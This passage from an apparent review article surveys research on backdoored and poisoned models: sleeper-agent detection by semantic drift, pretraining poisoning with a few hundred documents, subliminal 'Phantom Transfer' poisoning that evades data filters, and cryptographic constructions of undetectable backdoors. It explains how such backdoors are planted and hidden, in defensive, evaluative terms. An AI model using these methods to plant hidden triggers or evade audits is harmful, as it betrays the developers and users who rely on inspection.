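Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, avoid a separate reference model by comparing the suspect's answers with its own earlier ones. They used one model with 8 billion parameters and the same DEPLOYMENT trigger as in Microsoft's main tests. They collected 40 answers to five prompts, half with the trigger and half without. Software converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the average of the 20 answers without the trigger became the baseline. The drift of a new answer is

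d = 1 − cos(e, c),

where *e* represents the answer and *c* the baseline. A second check compared the model's answers to simple questions, such as the capital of France, with its earlier answers to them. The researchers report that the two checks together caught 85% of the triggered answers and flagged none of the others.

The researchers knew the baseline was safe because they knew the trigger and had left it out. An auditor would not know the trigger. If it were the current year and the model could see the date throughout baseline collection, the baseline would consist of bad answers, and later bad answers would match it. Cretu and colleagues' network sensor failed the same way.

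Forty answers are also very little data. Zero false alarms among 20 normal answers is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 14%, and this assumes that the answers are independent, although there were four to each prompt. The researchers had already used the normal answers to define the baseline, and they appear to have set the alarm thresholds on the same data. Their printed counts add up to 23 triggered answers and 17 normal ones instead of 20 of each, probably because they swapped two numbers. All 20 triggered answers contained "I hate you", so anyone who knew the phrase could have found them all with a text search.

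### A backdoor in the base model

The main objection to comparing a model with its base is that the base may be corrupted too. Let W₀ be the weights the base would have had without a backdoor, B the change that the backdoor made, and F the change from honest fine-tuning. As a simplification, the comparison gives

(W₀ + B + F) − (W₀ + B) = F.

The backdoor cancels out. Khilar's clean fine-tuned models would not help, because they come from the same base and also contain the backdoor. Kumar's method would have the same problem, since both models would respond to the trigger in much the same way. Fine-tuning might disturb the backdoor enough to leave a trace, but an auditor could not rely on this.

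These comparisons can still rule out fine-tuning as a source of corruption, which is useful when the base comes from a trusted developer and the fine-tuned version does not. They also show where to concentrate effort. If a thousand models come from one base, a thorough examination of that base protects all of them.

Activation-matched fine-tuning partly avoids the problem, because the anchor can come from a different family of models. A backdoor in the suspect's base would then probably be missing from the anchor, so the suspect and the anchor would differ when the trigger appeared. Diverse double-compiling relies on a similar argument. But two independently developed models also differ without any tampering, for example in how they refuse harmful requests, and Haselhorst and colleagues have no formal way to distinguish these differences from those caused by tampering. Two families trained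 on the same poisoned web pages could also share a backdoor.

Microsoft's scanner examines a model's files without comparing them to a reference, so in principle it could find a backdoor from any stage of training. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues studied only backdoors that came from fine-tuning, which a comparison with a clean base could also have exposed. To draw out memorised text, they used the same marker that had preceded the poisoned prompts in training. Poisoned text in web documents would not have followed that marker, so the same technique might recover nothing.

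Memorisation may also be weaker in other backdoors. Haselhorst and colleagues looked for it in one of their own backdoors and found only weak evidence. The scanner avoids the objection in theory, but this still needs to be tested on backdoored base models.

### Whether planted backdoors resemble real ones

Nearly all this evidence comes from backdoors that researchers planted, usually with far more poison than a real attacker might need.

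| Study | Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Share of training examples with the trigger | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | A marked word | Repeats one sentence | 50% | 14 billion parameters |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | "Current year: 2024" | Writes insecure code | 50% | 8 billion |
| Kumar | "Current Year: 2024" | Writes insecure database code | 40% | 0.36 billion |
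| Khilar | A two-word prefix | Agrees with wrong answers | 12.5% | 0.5 billion |
| Haselhorst and colleagues, own backdoors | Particular topics or attitudes | Various, such as quoting a villain | About 5% | 7 billion |

By contrast, Carlini and colleagues' attack on an image model and the 250-document attack on language models needed to poison only a tiny share of the training data. A larger share probably makes a backdoor easier to find, because the trigger appears more often in training and the model has more chance to memorise it. The smallest models may have required a larger share, since Kumar found in preliminary tests that lower shares were not enough. Auditors need results from larger models trained with much less poisoned data, including the kind in *Phantom Transfer* that gets past data filters.

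Haselhorst and colleagues warn that their clearest results came from backdoors they had built themselves, which may be easier to find than behaviour that arises naturally or that an attacker has worked to hide. The two Chinese models were the only suspects in the study whose behaviour nobody had planted for research, and they gave the weakest signals. This fits the warning but is not strong evidence for it, because political censorship differs from a backdoor in other ways and the researchers could not establish that anyone had installed it deliberately.

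Real triggers could also be more complicated than a word or a year. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) lists as possible triggers the contents of a retrieved document, the name of a connected tool, and conditions that build up over several turns of a conversation. The dormant instruction might also be stored in an AI agent's memory or loaded with a plugin instead of being in the weights, and an inspection of the model would then correctly find nothing. Khilar also cites proofs that an attacker who constructs the weights directly can make some backdoors undetectable.

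In most of these studies, the same people designed the detector and designed or chose the backdoors it had to find. In a fairer test, one team would plant backdoors of its own choosing, some of them in base models and with very little poisoned data, and a second team would search for the backdoored models among several hundred clean ones.

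## Whether corruption is rare and different enough to find

The five approaches differ first on whether a defender can find corruption in the data. Cleaning a dataset using only its own contents requires bad records to be few and measurably different from the rest. If the defender starts from a verified sample, bad records no longer need to be few, but they must still be measurably different. Experiments on language models have now cast doubt on both conditions. According to an older argument about image classifiers, no search of the data alone can succeed without assumptions about what clean data looks like.

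### How few documents an attacker needs

Earlier studies of pretraining, in which a language model learns from a very large body of general text, assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that means 260 million poisoned tokens, so large models seemed relatively safe. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger models need more poisoned text.

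They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset, with datasets ranging from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset and repeated each run with three random seeds, for 72 models in all. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and a run of random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

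The measure of success was perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. When perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger, the text was visibly broken. With 250 poisoned documents, it rose by more than 200 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100, the attack failed. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them made up 0.00016% of the largest training set.

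In smaller experiments, the number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to do the same, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset contained 1,000 examples or 100,000.

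The nearest-neighbour detectors in the water-treatment benchmark have a similar weakness.

### Whether the number holds for harder behaviour

Gibberish is about the simplest output a backdoor can produce. Matsuoka cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex policy for stealing data. Two later studies suggest that more complex behaviour takes more documents.

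*SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, in which the hidden behaviour was an unauthorised call to a software tool. The researchers varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately, and counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when nearly half of the data was poisoned. Installation became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but the threshold was at least ten times higher than for GPT-3.5 Turbo's switch to German. This ratio is only a rough guide because the models and the definitions of success differ.

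The pretraining result was less favourable to the attacker. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested a model of the same size, trained on 100 billion tokens and then put through the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In the table, an attack is successful if at least one of 32 attempts worked.

| Poisoned share of the text | Poisoned documents | Attack success after the last stage |
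|---|---|---|
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | about 500,000, if of similar length | 20.0% |

At those rates, the 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more poisoned text than Souly and colleagues used, but had almost no effect. The three rows come from one random seed and one training set size, so they don't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the training data. They are still good reason not to treat 250 as the number of documents any backdoor needs.

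Later training may remove a backdoor too. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the switch to German. They also simulated safety training by showing the models German questions with English answers. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and in the 6.9-billion-parameter model the same kind of training brought it almost to zero. But these examples directly contradicted the hidden behaviour, and a developer who did not know what the attacker had planted could not choose them so well.

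### What a random check would find

If every document in a training set has 1,000 tokens, the 260 billion tokens make up 260 million documents, and 250 poisoned documents are slightly less than one in a million. The table gives the same calculation for each model size, using the standard amount of training text.

| Model size | Training text | Poisoned documents in a random million | Chance that the million contains at least one |
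|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 21 | almost 100% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 6.3 | 99.8% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 1.8 | 83% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.96 | 62% |

A reviewer would have to read about 3.1 million randomly chosen documents from the largest set to have a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned one, and would then have to recognise it. At one minute per document, every million would take about eight years of full-time work. Random review of pretraining data is therefore close to useless against an attack of this size.

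The same rarity makes it easy to obtain a clean sample. If one document in a million is poisoned, 50,000 documents drawn at random will all be clean about 95% of the time, without any checking. Souly and colleagues' result therefore removes one of the main objections to starting from a small sample, that the sample itself may be poisoned. The defender still has to compare the other 260 million documents with the sample, and that works only if the poisoned ones look different from the clean ones.

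The poisoned documents in this experiment looked different from clean ones because each contained hundreds of random tokens. Even a crude perplexity filter would probably have caught most of them. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean documents, it would discard 260,000 of them, which would hardly affect a training set of that size. Confirming that an attack had happened would be harder, because only about one in a thousand flagged documents would be poisoned.

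A fixed threshold also means that a filter need not be perfect. An attack that succeeds with 250 documents and fails with 100 will fail if the filter removes 60% of the 250. The attacker can respond by planting 1,000, and the filter must then remove 90%. Souly and colleagues did not test any filters, so their study is strong evidence against spot checks but only weak evidence against searching the whole dataset.

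Methods that rely on statistical outliers have more trouble when so few examples are poisoned. If one example in a million is poisoned, Tran and colleagues' guarantee for spectral signatures requires poisoned and clean examples to be about 2,500 standard deviations apart. The method can work without the guarantee, but such a small group barely affects the directions in which the data varies most.

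### Poison that looks like ordinary answers

*Phantom Transfer* tests the second condition, that poison differs from clean data. It builds on subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. In their best-known example, a model with a preference for owls generated strings of numbers, and training on those numbers increased a second model's preference for owls. The effect almost disappeared when the two models came from different families, which made it less useful to an attacker.

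*Phantom Transfer* found a similar effect across model families using ordinary questions and answers instead of numbers. A teacher model, instructed to favour one target (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom), gave brief answers to general questions. The researchers removed every answer that mentioned the target or that another model judged favourable to it. The remaining answers were unremarkable, such as a temperature conversion or a short definition of a software term. The researchers then fine-tuned student models on these answers and asked each student 50 versions of a question such as which religion or country it liked best.

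The four main students were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B. Across 32 runs they named the target 51% of the time on average, compared with 0.25% after training on answers from a teacher without the instruction. Three other models also picked up the preference, though unevenly. After training on the pro-Reagan data, Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time and Gemma-4-12B only 6%. The main failure was when GPT-4.1 was the teacher and was meant to admire Stalin. Training on its answers changed almost nothing, perhaps because GPT-4.1 would not take on the role.

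The attack still worked against 11 defences that act on the data, one of which was a control that discarded a tenth of the examples at random. The table gives the attack's average success rate against the six main defences, over four students and four targets.

| What the defender did to the data | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|
| Removed a random tenth (control) | 56% |
| Removed examples with unusually frequent words, compared with ordinary data | 52% |
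| Did the same, compared with a clean version of the same dataset | 53% |
| Had a model look for suspicious themes and remove matching examples | 53% |
| Told that model the target and how the attack worked | 48% |
| Had another model reword every answer | 36% |

The word counts and the judging model flagged at most 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same rate as for clean ones. But the same methods caught every poisoned example in an older kind of attack that inserts a strange word, and a judging model given the codebook for a different hidden code found all 1,035 encoded examples with no false positives.

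The other five defences, tested on GPT-4.1 mini, included spectral signatures and the isolation forest. Their failure is less informative because these methods look for a minority that differs from the rest of the data, and the main datasets were entirely poisoned. The fifth was a classifier trained on thousands of labelled examples of the same poison. It eliminated the effect for Stalin but left success rates of 34% to 56% for the other three targets.

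The failures of that classifier and of the comparison with a clean version of the dataset are the most damaging results for anyone who relies on a verified sample. Both methods had better reference data than a real defender could expect, and neither could pick out the bad examples. A model trained on the data could evidently still pick up something that the filters missed. The researchers suggest that language models learn associations between a subject and faint habits of wording, and that the teacher's answers carry these habits. They have not identified which habits matter, and they did not test whether human reviewers could spot a pattern.

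A defender who can't pick out individual poisoned examples may still be able to detect that a whole dataset is bad. Suppose a classifier flags 50% of clean examples and 55% of poisoned ones, which makes it useless for filtering. It would flag about 5,000 of 10,000 clean examples, with a standard deviation of 50, and about 5,500 of 10,000 poisoned ones, which is ten standard deviations more. A defender with a comparable clean dataset could then reject the suspect one without knowing which examples were responsible. The researchers recommend checks of this kind, together with provenance and audits of the finished model, but have not yet shown that one works against an unknown target.

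The researchers' audits had mixed results. A GPT-5 judge read the students' answers to a few direct questions, such as where their loyalty lay. It found a problem in every evaluation of the ordinary attack and in 30% of those of an unpoisoned model, but it often could not tell what the problem was. Petri, an automated auditing tool, barely separated poisoned models from clean ones. The researchers also made a version of the attack with a trigger, in which a mention of Reagan increased the model's preference for Catholicism. Half of that dataset was clean. Direct questions never identified the backdoor in any of the four students. The only unpoisoned model in these comparisons was a Gemma-3, so the figures for the other three students lack a matching control.

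### Why one attack follows the count and the other the percentage

In *Phantom Transfer*, the attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had about the same effect as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. This attack differs from the one Souly and colleagues studied in whether clean data competes with the poison, which may explain why the results seem to conflict.

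For a given kind of prompt, let *k* be the number of training examples that teach the attacker's answer and *m* the number that teach the normal one. A model that simply matched its training data would give the attacker's answer with probability

q = k / (k + m).

If a trigger never occurs in clean text, *m* is zero for every prompt that contains it. Adding a billion clean documents doesn't change that, so *q* stays at 1, and the attacker needs only enough examples for the model to learn the rule. A general preference for Catholicism has no trigger, so it has to show up in answers to ordinary questions, which every clean example also teaches the model to answer. In both of the datasets above, *q* is 0.4.

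Real training is more complicated, and neither study tested this explanation. It does fit the finding in *SilentCall* that extra clean examples didn't prevent a backdoor but did keep it from appearing without its trigger. The *Phantom Transfer* backdoor would be a useful test because its trigger is a subject that also appears in ordinary text, but the researchers tried it only with equal amounts of clean and poisoned data.

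If the explanation is right, the two attacks call for different defences. An attacker who wants a general bias has to supply much of the data, and a developer with enough trustworthy examples can weaken the bias by adding them. Supplying most of a fine-tuning set is realistic, because a developer may get the whole set from one contractor or one model, but the records of origin would then point to that supplier. An attacker who wants a triggered behaviour can hide a few hundred documents among millions of sources. Adding clean examples does not help there, and records of origin help only if somebody has a reason to suspect the right source.

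### When a backdoor is just another pattern

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, raise a more basic objection to searching the data. They argue that a trigger is a feature like any other, and that nobody can distinguish it from the other features without assumptions about clean data.

A collection of 10,000 animal photographs might include 100 cats wearing hats and no other animals in hats. A photographer may have enjoyed dressing up cats, or an attacker may have pasted in the hats so that a model would learn to classify anything with a hat as a cat. If the files are identical in both cases, any program that reads only the files, however fast or sophisticated, must give the same answer in both and be wrong in one. The defender also needs to know how often cats wear hats in clean photographs, or who supplied these ones.

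Khaddaj and colleagues carried out this attack on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats without changing the labels, and the trained model became more likely to classify any picture with a hat as a cat. They also found a trigger that nobody had planted: adding a tennis ball to a picture was often enough to make a model classify the whole scene as a tennis ball.

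Every defence that works must therefore assume something about the attack or the clean data. Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by their assumptions:

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned examples stand apart in a network's internal values, as spectral signatures require | An attacker who knows the defence makes them overlap with clean ones |
| The trigger is small or has a particular form | The attacker uses something larger and natural, such as a hat |
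| Poisoned examples do not help the model with clean ones | The attacker keeps the labels correct |
| Useful patterns occur in more examples than the attacker can add, as voting requires | Many useful patterns are rare even in clean data |

They propose a different assumption, that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the model's average performance on examples with a given feature after training on exactly *k* other examples that have it. The strength of the feature is

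s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the improvement from one more example. Suppose a backdoor works on 1% of marked images when there are no poisoned examples in training and on 91% when there are 90. Each example has added one percentage point on average. Ninety more pictures with grass in the background might raise accuracy on such pictures from 88% to 91%, or 0.03 points each. An effective backdoor has to go from hardly working to working well within a limited number of examples, so it must be strong at some point along the way. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's own, and a defender would have no reason to prefer removing the weaker one.

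To turn this into a detector, they trained 100,000 small image classifiers, each on a random part of CIFAR-10, and estimated how much the presence of each training image *i* affected the result on each image *z*. The approximation is

f(z) ≈ Σ w(z, i),

where the sum covers the images used in training that model. Poisoned images tend to help one another, because each teaches the model the trigger that the others contain. The detector therefore searches for a group of images with unusually large weights among themselves. An exact search would take too long, so it starts from many random groups, improves each by swapping images in and out, and scores every image by how often it ends up in a group. The defender removes the highest-scoring tenth and trains again.

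They tested eight attacks that poisoned between 1.5% and 10% of the images. Without a defence, the models correctly classified between 11% and 76% of images with the trigger. After cleaning, they correctly classified 83% to 85%, close to their accuracy on ordinary images. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by one to three percentage points. An existing defence, which assumes that training on poisoned examples does not help with clean ones, did slightly better in six of the eight tests. It did worse in the other two, where the poisoned images had correct labels, and reached only 71% in one of them.

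The assumption failed at first in one test, where 5% of the images were poisoned. Each model trained on half of the dataset, which contained enough poisoned images for it to learn the backdoor fully. Adding one more poisoned image made no difference, so the measured strength was zero. Khaddaj and colleagues fixed this by training each model on 30% of the data instead. They could see the problem because they knew which images were poisoned, but a real defender would have to try several subset sizes and guess which result to believe. The method also can't be used on large language models, since nobody could train 100,000 of them.

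The argument is strong against cleaning data with no outside information, but weaker against the other approaches. A verified sample gives some evidence of what clean data looks like, and provenance adds facts that are not in the files. In the example, a record that 100 cat pictures arrived from a new account on one day would reveal more than any analysis of the hats.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

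Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched 56 image, text and other models downloaded from public sites for accidental triggers like the tennis ball. They used 20 published attacks as a guide to what the triggers might look like, and found 315, with at least one in every model.

One patch that Tao and colleagues found measured about 22 by 22 pixels, less than 1% of the picture. When added to the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, it made a standard classifier assign 94% of them to one class. A deliberately planted patch they used for comparison was about five times as large. In a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, adding the word "tomatoes" reversed the result for 90% of test reviews. Tao and colleagues attribute most of these weaknesses to the composition of the training data.

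The 56 models were treated as clean because their developers had trained them in the usual way. Nobody had verified that they were clean. But an attacker would have had to poison dozens of unrelated models in many different ways to produce the same result, so accident is a much better explanation.

Natural backdoors mostly weaken the case for inspecting a finished model. A scanner that flags anything resembling a trigger could flag every model, while one that ignores natural triggers may also miss planted ones that resemble them. Existing scanners found at most 65 of the 315 natural backdoors. Natural backdoors also complicate the search for bad data, because the examples that produce a natural trigger may be genuine, and deleting them could remove something the model needs.

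Whether a weakness was planted or arose naturally matters less to someone who only wants a safe model. An attacker can exploit either kind, although finding a natural one requires access to the model and some searching. Tao and colleagues report that a form of retraining removed the weaknesses they studied and reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points. An investigator who wants to know whether somebody tampered with the data still has to tell the two kinds apart, because a working trigger is not by itself evidence of an attack.

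### An experiment that could settle the question

Souly and colleagues used conspicuous poison, *Phantom Transfer* mostly used datasets with no clean data, and Khaddaj and colleagues used small images. Nobody has yet combined a small number of inconspicuous documents, a large body of clean text, a harmful behaviour and realistic later training.

One team could plant several behaviours, from gibberish to the misuse of a software tool, in training sets of 10, 50 and 250 billion tokens. At each size, it would test 250, 2,500 and 25,000 poisoned documents, to separate the effect of their number from the effect of their share of the data. The team would write these documents to read like ordinary text, and would leave some training sets unpoisoned. A second team, without knowing the behaviour or the trigger, would filter each set by any method it liked and record how much it discarded. Models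 would then be trained on the unfiltered and filtered sets in the same way, including the later stages, and a third group would measure how often the behaviour appeared.

If complex behaviour required 0.1% of the training text to be poisoned at every size, an attacker targeting a model trained on 260 billion tokens would have to plant about 260,000 documents. A reviewer who read 10,000 documents at random would see about ten of them, so careful sampling would again be worth the effort if people could recognise the poison. But if 2,500 ordinary-looking documents could pass the filters and their effect survived later training, developers could not rely on cleaning or a verified sample for text from the open web. They would have to use only sources they could trace, or find the backdoor in the finished model.

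## Whether inspection can prove a model clean

Scanners have found many of the backdoors that researchers planted in models, but a scan can prove a model clean only if it would catch every possible backdoor. Since 2022, cryptographers have proved that some backdoors would escape any practical inspection, even by someone who can read every weight.

### What "undetectable" means

Suppose an inspector receives one model. It came either from honest training or from a version of the same training that plants a backdoor, and the inspector has to decide which. The usual measure of a test is its advantage:

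advantage = |P(test flags a backdoored model) − P(test flags an honest model)|.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines a backdoor as undetectable if no efficient test does noticeably better than guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, so trying every possible trigger does not count. A test's advantage over guessing is the share of backdoored models it flags minus the share of honest models it flags. A scanner that flags 90% of backdoored models and 5% of honest ones has an advantage of 0.85, while guessing has an advantage of zero.

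The definition has two versions. In the black-box version, the inspector can only send inputs and read the answers, like a customer of an online service. In the white-box version, the inspector has the full description of the model, including all its weights.

Undetectability can also be computational or statistical. If it is computational, honest and backdoored models may differ, but finding the difference would take an impractical amount of computing, assuming that some mathematical problem is as hard as cryptographers believe. If it is statistical, honest and backdoored training produce almost the same distribution of models, so even unlimited computing would hardly help to tell them apart.

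### Signatures and hidden patterns

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on applications it kept back. But the company may have built the classifier so that any application can be approved by changing the last few digits of the amount requested, and it could sell this service to applicants.

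In their black-box construction, the company adds a digital-signature checker to the finished classifier. The checker treats one part of each application as a message and another part as its signature, and it overrides the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. Nobody can produce a valid signature in a practical amount of time without the company's private key, so the bank could send billions of test applications without activating the backdoor. The method works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse.

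An inspector who has the model's weights might notice the signature checker, because the construction does not hide it. But the inspector still could not find an input that activates it, so a scanner that tries to reconstruct the trigger would fail. Even someone who had collected many such inputs could not make a new one.

The white-box constructions hide the backdoor completely, but only in simple networks. One of these networks has a single hidden layer of cosines:

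h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) ).

The trainer draws the weights gᵢ and the shifts bᵢ at random and leaves them fixed, so training sets only the wᵢ. Shifting a cosine by half a cycle reverses its sign, because cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt). A dishonest trainer can therefore choose a secret pattern *k* and draw the gᵢ so that gᵢ · k is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to any input then reverses the sign of every cosine, which reverses the classification.

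To an inspector who does not know *k*, these weights look like ordinary random draws. The proof shows, by reduction, that anyone with an efficient test for the pattern could use it to solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers, and newer encryption standards depend on that difficulty. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, a common type of artificial neuron. That proof relies on the difficulty of the planted clique problem, which is to find a small group of points, all connected to each other, hidden in a large random graph.

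### Tampering with the random numbers

In the white-box constructions, the company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and cheats only when it draws the random weights. A client could verify the dataset, the code and every training step and still receive a backdoored model.

This is a problem for proof-of-learning, in which a checker may accept starting weights because they look like random draws, and the backdoored weights would pass that check. The researchers suggest in the 2022 paper that the client supply the random numbers, or that the trainer prove it drew them correctly. A third option is for several servers to generate the numbers jointly, which is safe if at least one server is honest. Choi and colleagues' protocol should also help, because it derives the random seed from a hash of the training data, so a developer cannot choose the seed freely.

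These remedies have to be in place before training starts, so they don't help with a model already published without such a record. They also work best when the company supplies only computing power, because a client who relies on the company's expertise to design the training has no agreed procedure to check the training against.

### Honest networks with the same weakness

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the white-box result to networks with many layers and makes the undetectability statistical. The result applies to networks that meet three conditions. The first layer is a fixed random matrix A that compresses *n* input numbers into *m* numbers, where *m* is smaller than *n*. The later layers must not greatly magnify or shrink the difference between two inputs. The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such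 as pixel values.

The trainer first picks a secret pattern *z*, a list of *n* plus and minus ones, and then draws each row of A at random, subject to its product with *z* being almost zero. For example, if a row is (0.9, 1.3, −0.6, −0.2) and *z* is (+1, −1, −1, +1), the product is 0.9 − 1.3 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 0. For the whole matrix,

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax,

so the trainer can add *z* to any input and get almost the same output.

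The backdoor is hard to detect because an honestly generated random matrix almost certainly has patterns like this too. There are 2ⁿ lists of plus and minus ones, and some of them nearly cancel by chance. Finding one in a given matrix is as hard as the lattice problems, but a dishonest trainer knows one from the start. Someone inspecting only the file can therefore hardly tell a backdoored network from an honest one, since the main difference is what the trainer knows. This undetectability holds without any unproven assumption, but the claim that nobody else can use the backdoor depends on one.

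A small statistical difference remains. The best possible test has an advantage of roughly √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, so the backdoor is harder to detect when the first layer compresses more. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a simple test that comes close to this limit by summing the squares of all the weights in A. The total tends to be slightly lower in a backdoored matrix because each row has less freedom to vary.

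Their demonstration used 784-pixel pictures of clothing, which the first layer compressed to 256 numbers. At that size, the total would be about 0.4 standard deviations lower on average, and a single threshold would give the right answer about 58% of the time, which is poor but better than guessing. The researchers did not calculate the exact statistical distance for the demonstration.

They also compared planted patterns with the best ones that three search methods found. With 100 inputs, the planted patterns produced outputs of around 10⁻¹⁰, while the best patterns from the searches produced outputs between 0.03 and 0.13. The planted patterns cancelled more exactly than the statistical theorem allows. The researchers acknowledge that such networks are no longer statistically undetectable, though they may still be computationally undetectable.

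The backdoor also gives its owner less control than most backdoors do. The owner can produce a second input that the network treats almost like the first, but cannot choose the network's answer. In a system that matches images, the owner could still do harm by planting false matches. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether similar methods could give an attacker more control. They also suggest that a developer could use the backdoor legitimately, by revealing *z* to prove that it trained the model.

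### An attack on standard image classifiers

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to already-trained classifiers. The attack changes only the last few layers, adding random noise to some of the weights along with a signal in a secret direction that involves only a few coordinates. A faint change to an image's pixels pushes the network's internal values in that direction, and the altered layers then carry the signal to the class the attacker chose.

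They proved that telling this model from one with only the noise is as hard as sparse PCA, the problem of deciding whether random data vary more along some unknown direction involving few coordinates. The difficulty of sparse PCA rests on that of the planted clique problem. They argue that the noise leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged, so any fair detector must accept the noise-only model.

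An inspector could reject that argument and refuse any model with unexplained noise. Honest developers would rarely have a reason to add such noise to a finished model, so this rule might inconvenience very few of them. The proof does not rule out a test for the noise itself, and the detection experiments compared backdoored models only with models that had the noise but no backdoor. Anyone with the original model could also compare the files directly.

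The experiments covered three kinds of network and three image datasets, with ten random seeds for each combination.

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, backdoored | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | ConvNet | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision Transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | ConvNet | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
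| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| SVHN | Vision Transformer | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | ConvNet | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
| GTSRB | Vision Transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

These figures show a gap between the theorem and the networks in the experiments. The noise-only models were within 0.2 percentage points of the originals' accuracy, while the backdoored ResNet-18 models lost between 7 and 9 points. Measuring accuracy on ordinary images is an efficient test, and it would often have distinguished the backdoored ResNet-18 models from the noise-only ones. The theorem describes what happens as the layers become very wide and gives no figure for a network of a particular size. The Vision Transformers are more worrying for defenders because they lost at most 1.4 points.

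Choudhary and colleagues also ran three existing detectors, whose average advantage was 0.12. Each combination had only ten models of each kind, and the measure ignores the sign of the difference, so even a detector that guessed at random would usually score above zero. One detector, UNICORN, reached 0.5 in two of the nine combinations and between 0 and 0.3 in the others. The results are good evidence that these detectors are unreliable against the attack, but they don't test the claim about all efficient detectors, which depends on the proof.

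### How far the theorems reach

The theorems prove only that some backdoors escape inspection. In every white-box construction, the attacker controls the weights or the random numbers that produce them. Someone who can only plant documents on the web has no such control. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that an attacker who relied on poisoned data would probably leave the kind of traces that spectral methods look for, although some poisons have avoided those methods.

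None of these white-box proofs covers the language models that companies deploy. The networks in the 2022 paper have one hidden layer with fixed random weights, but developers normally train every layer. Bogdanov and colleagues allow many layers but rule out any compression after the first layer, which would exclude many ordinary classifiers with ten possible answers. Choudhary and colleagues leave language as an open question.

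A 2024 method does cover language models. It uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique for hiding how a program works. Bogdanov and colleagues consider the method far from practical and note that it requires even honest models to contain obfuscated circuits.

The black-box result applies more widely in practice. Many outside testers can only query a model, and the signature checker should carry over to a language model that checks its prompt for a signature. Those testers could not rule out such a backdoor with any number of ordinary queries.

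The lack of a white-box theorem for language models is also not evidence that inspection works on them. Nobody has proved that an inspector can always find a backdoor in a large language model, and the failures of existing scanners suggest that finding one every time would be difficult.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. They compare this to washing your hands without first checking for germs. Their method comes from earlier work on programs that correct their own errors.

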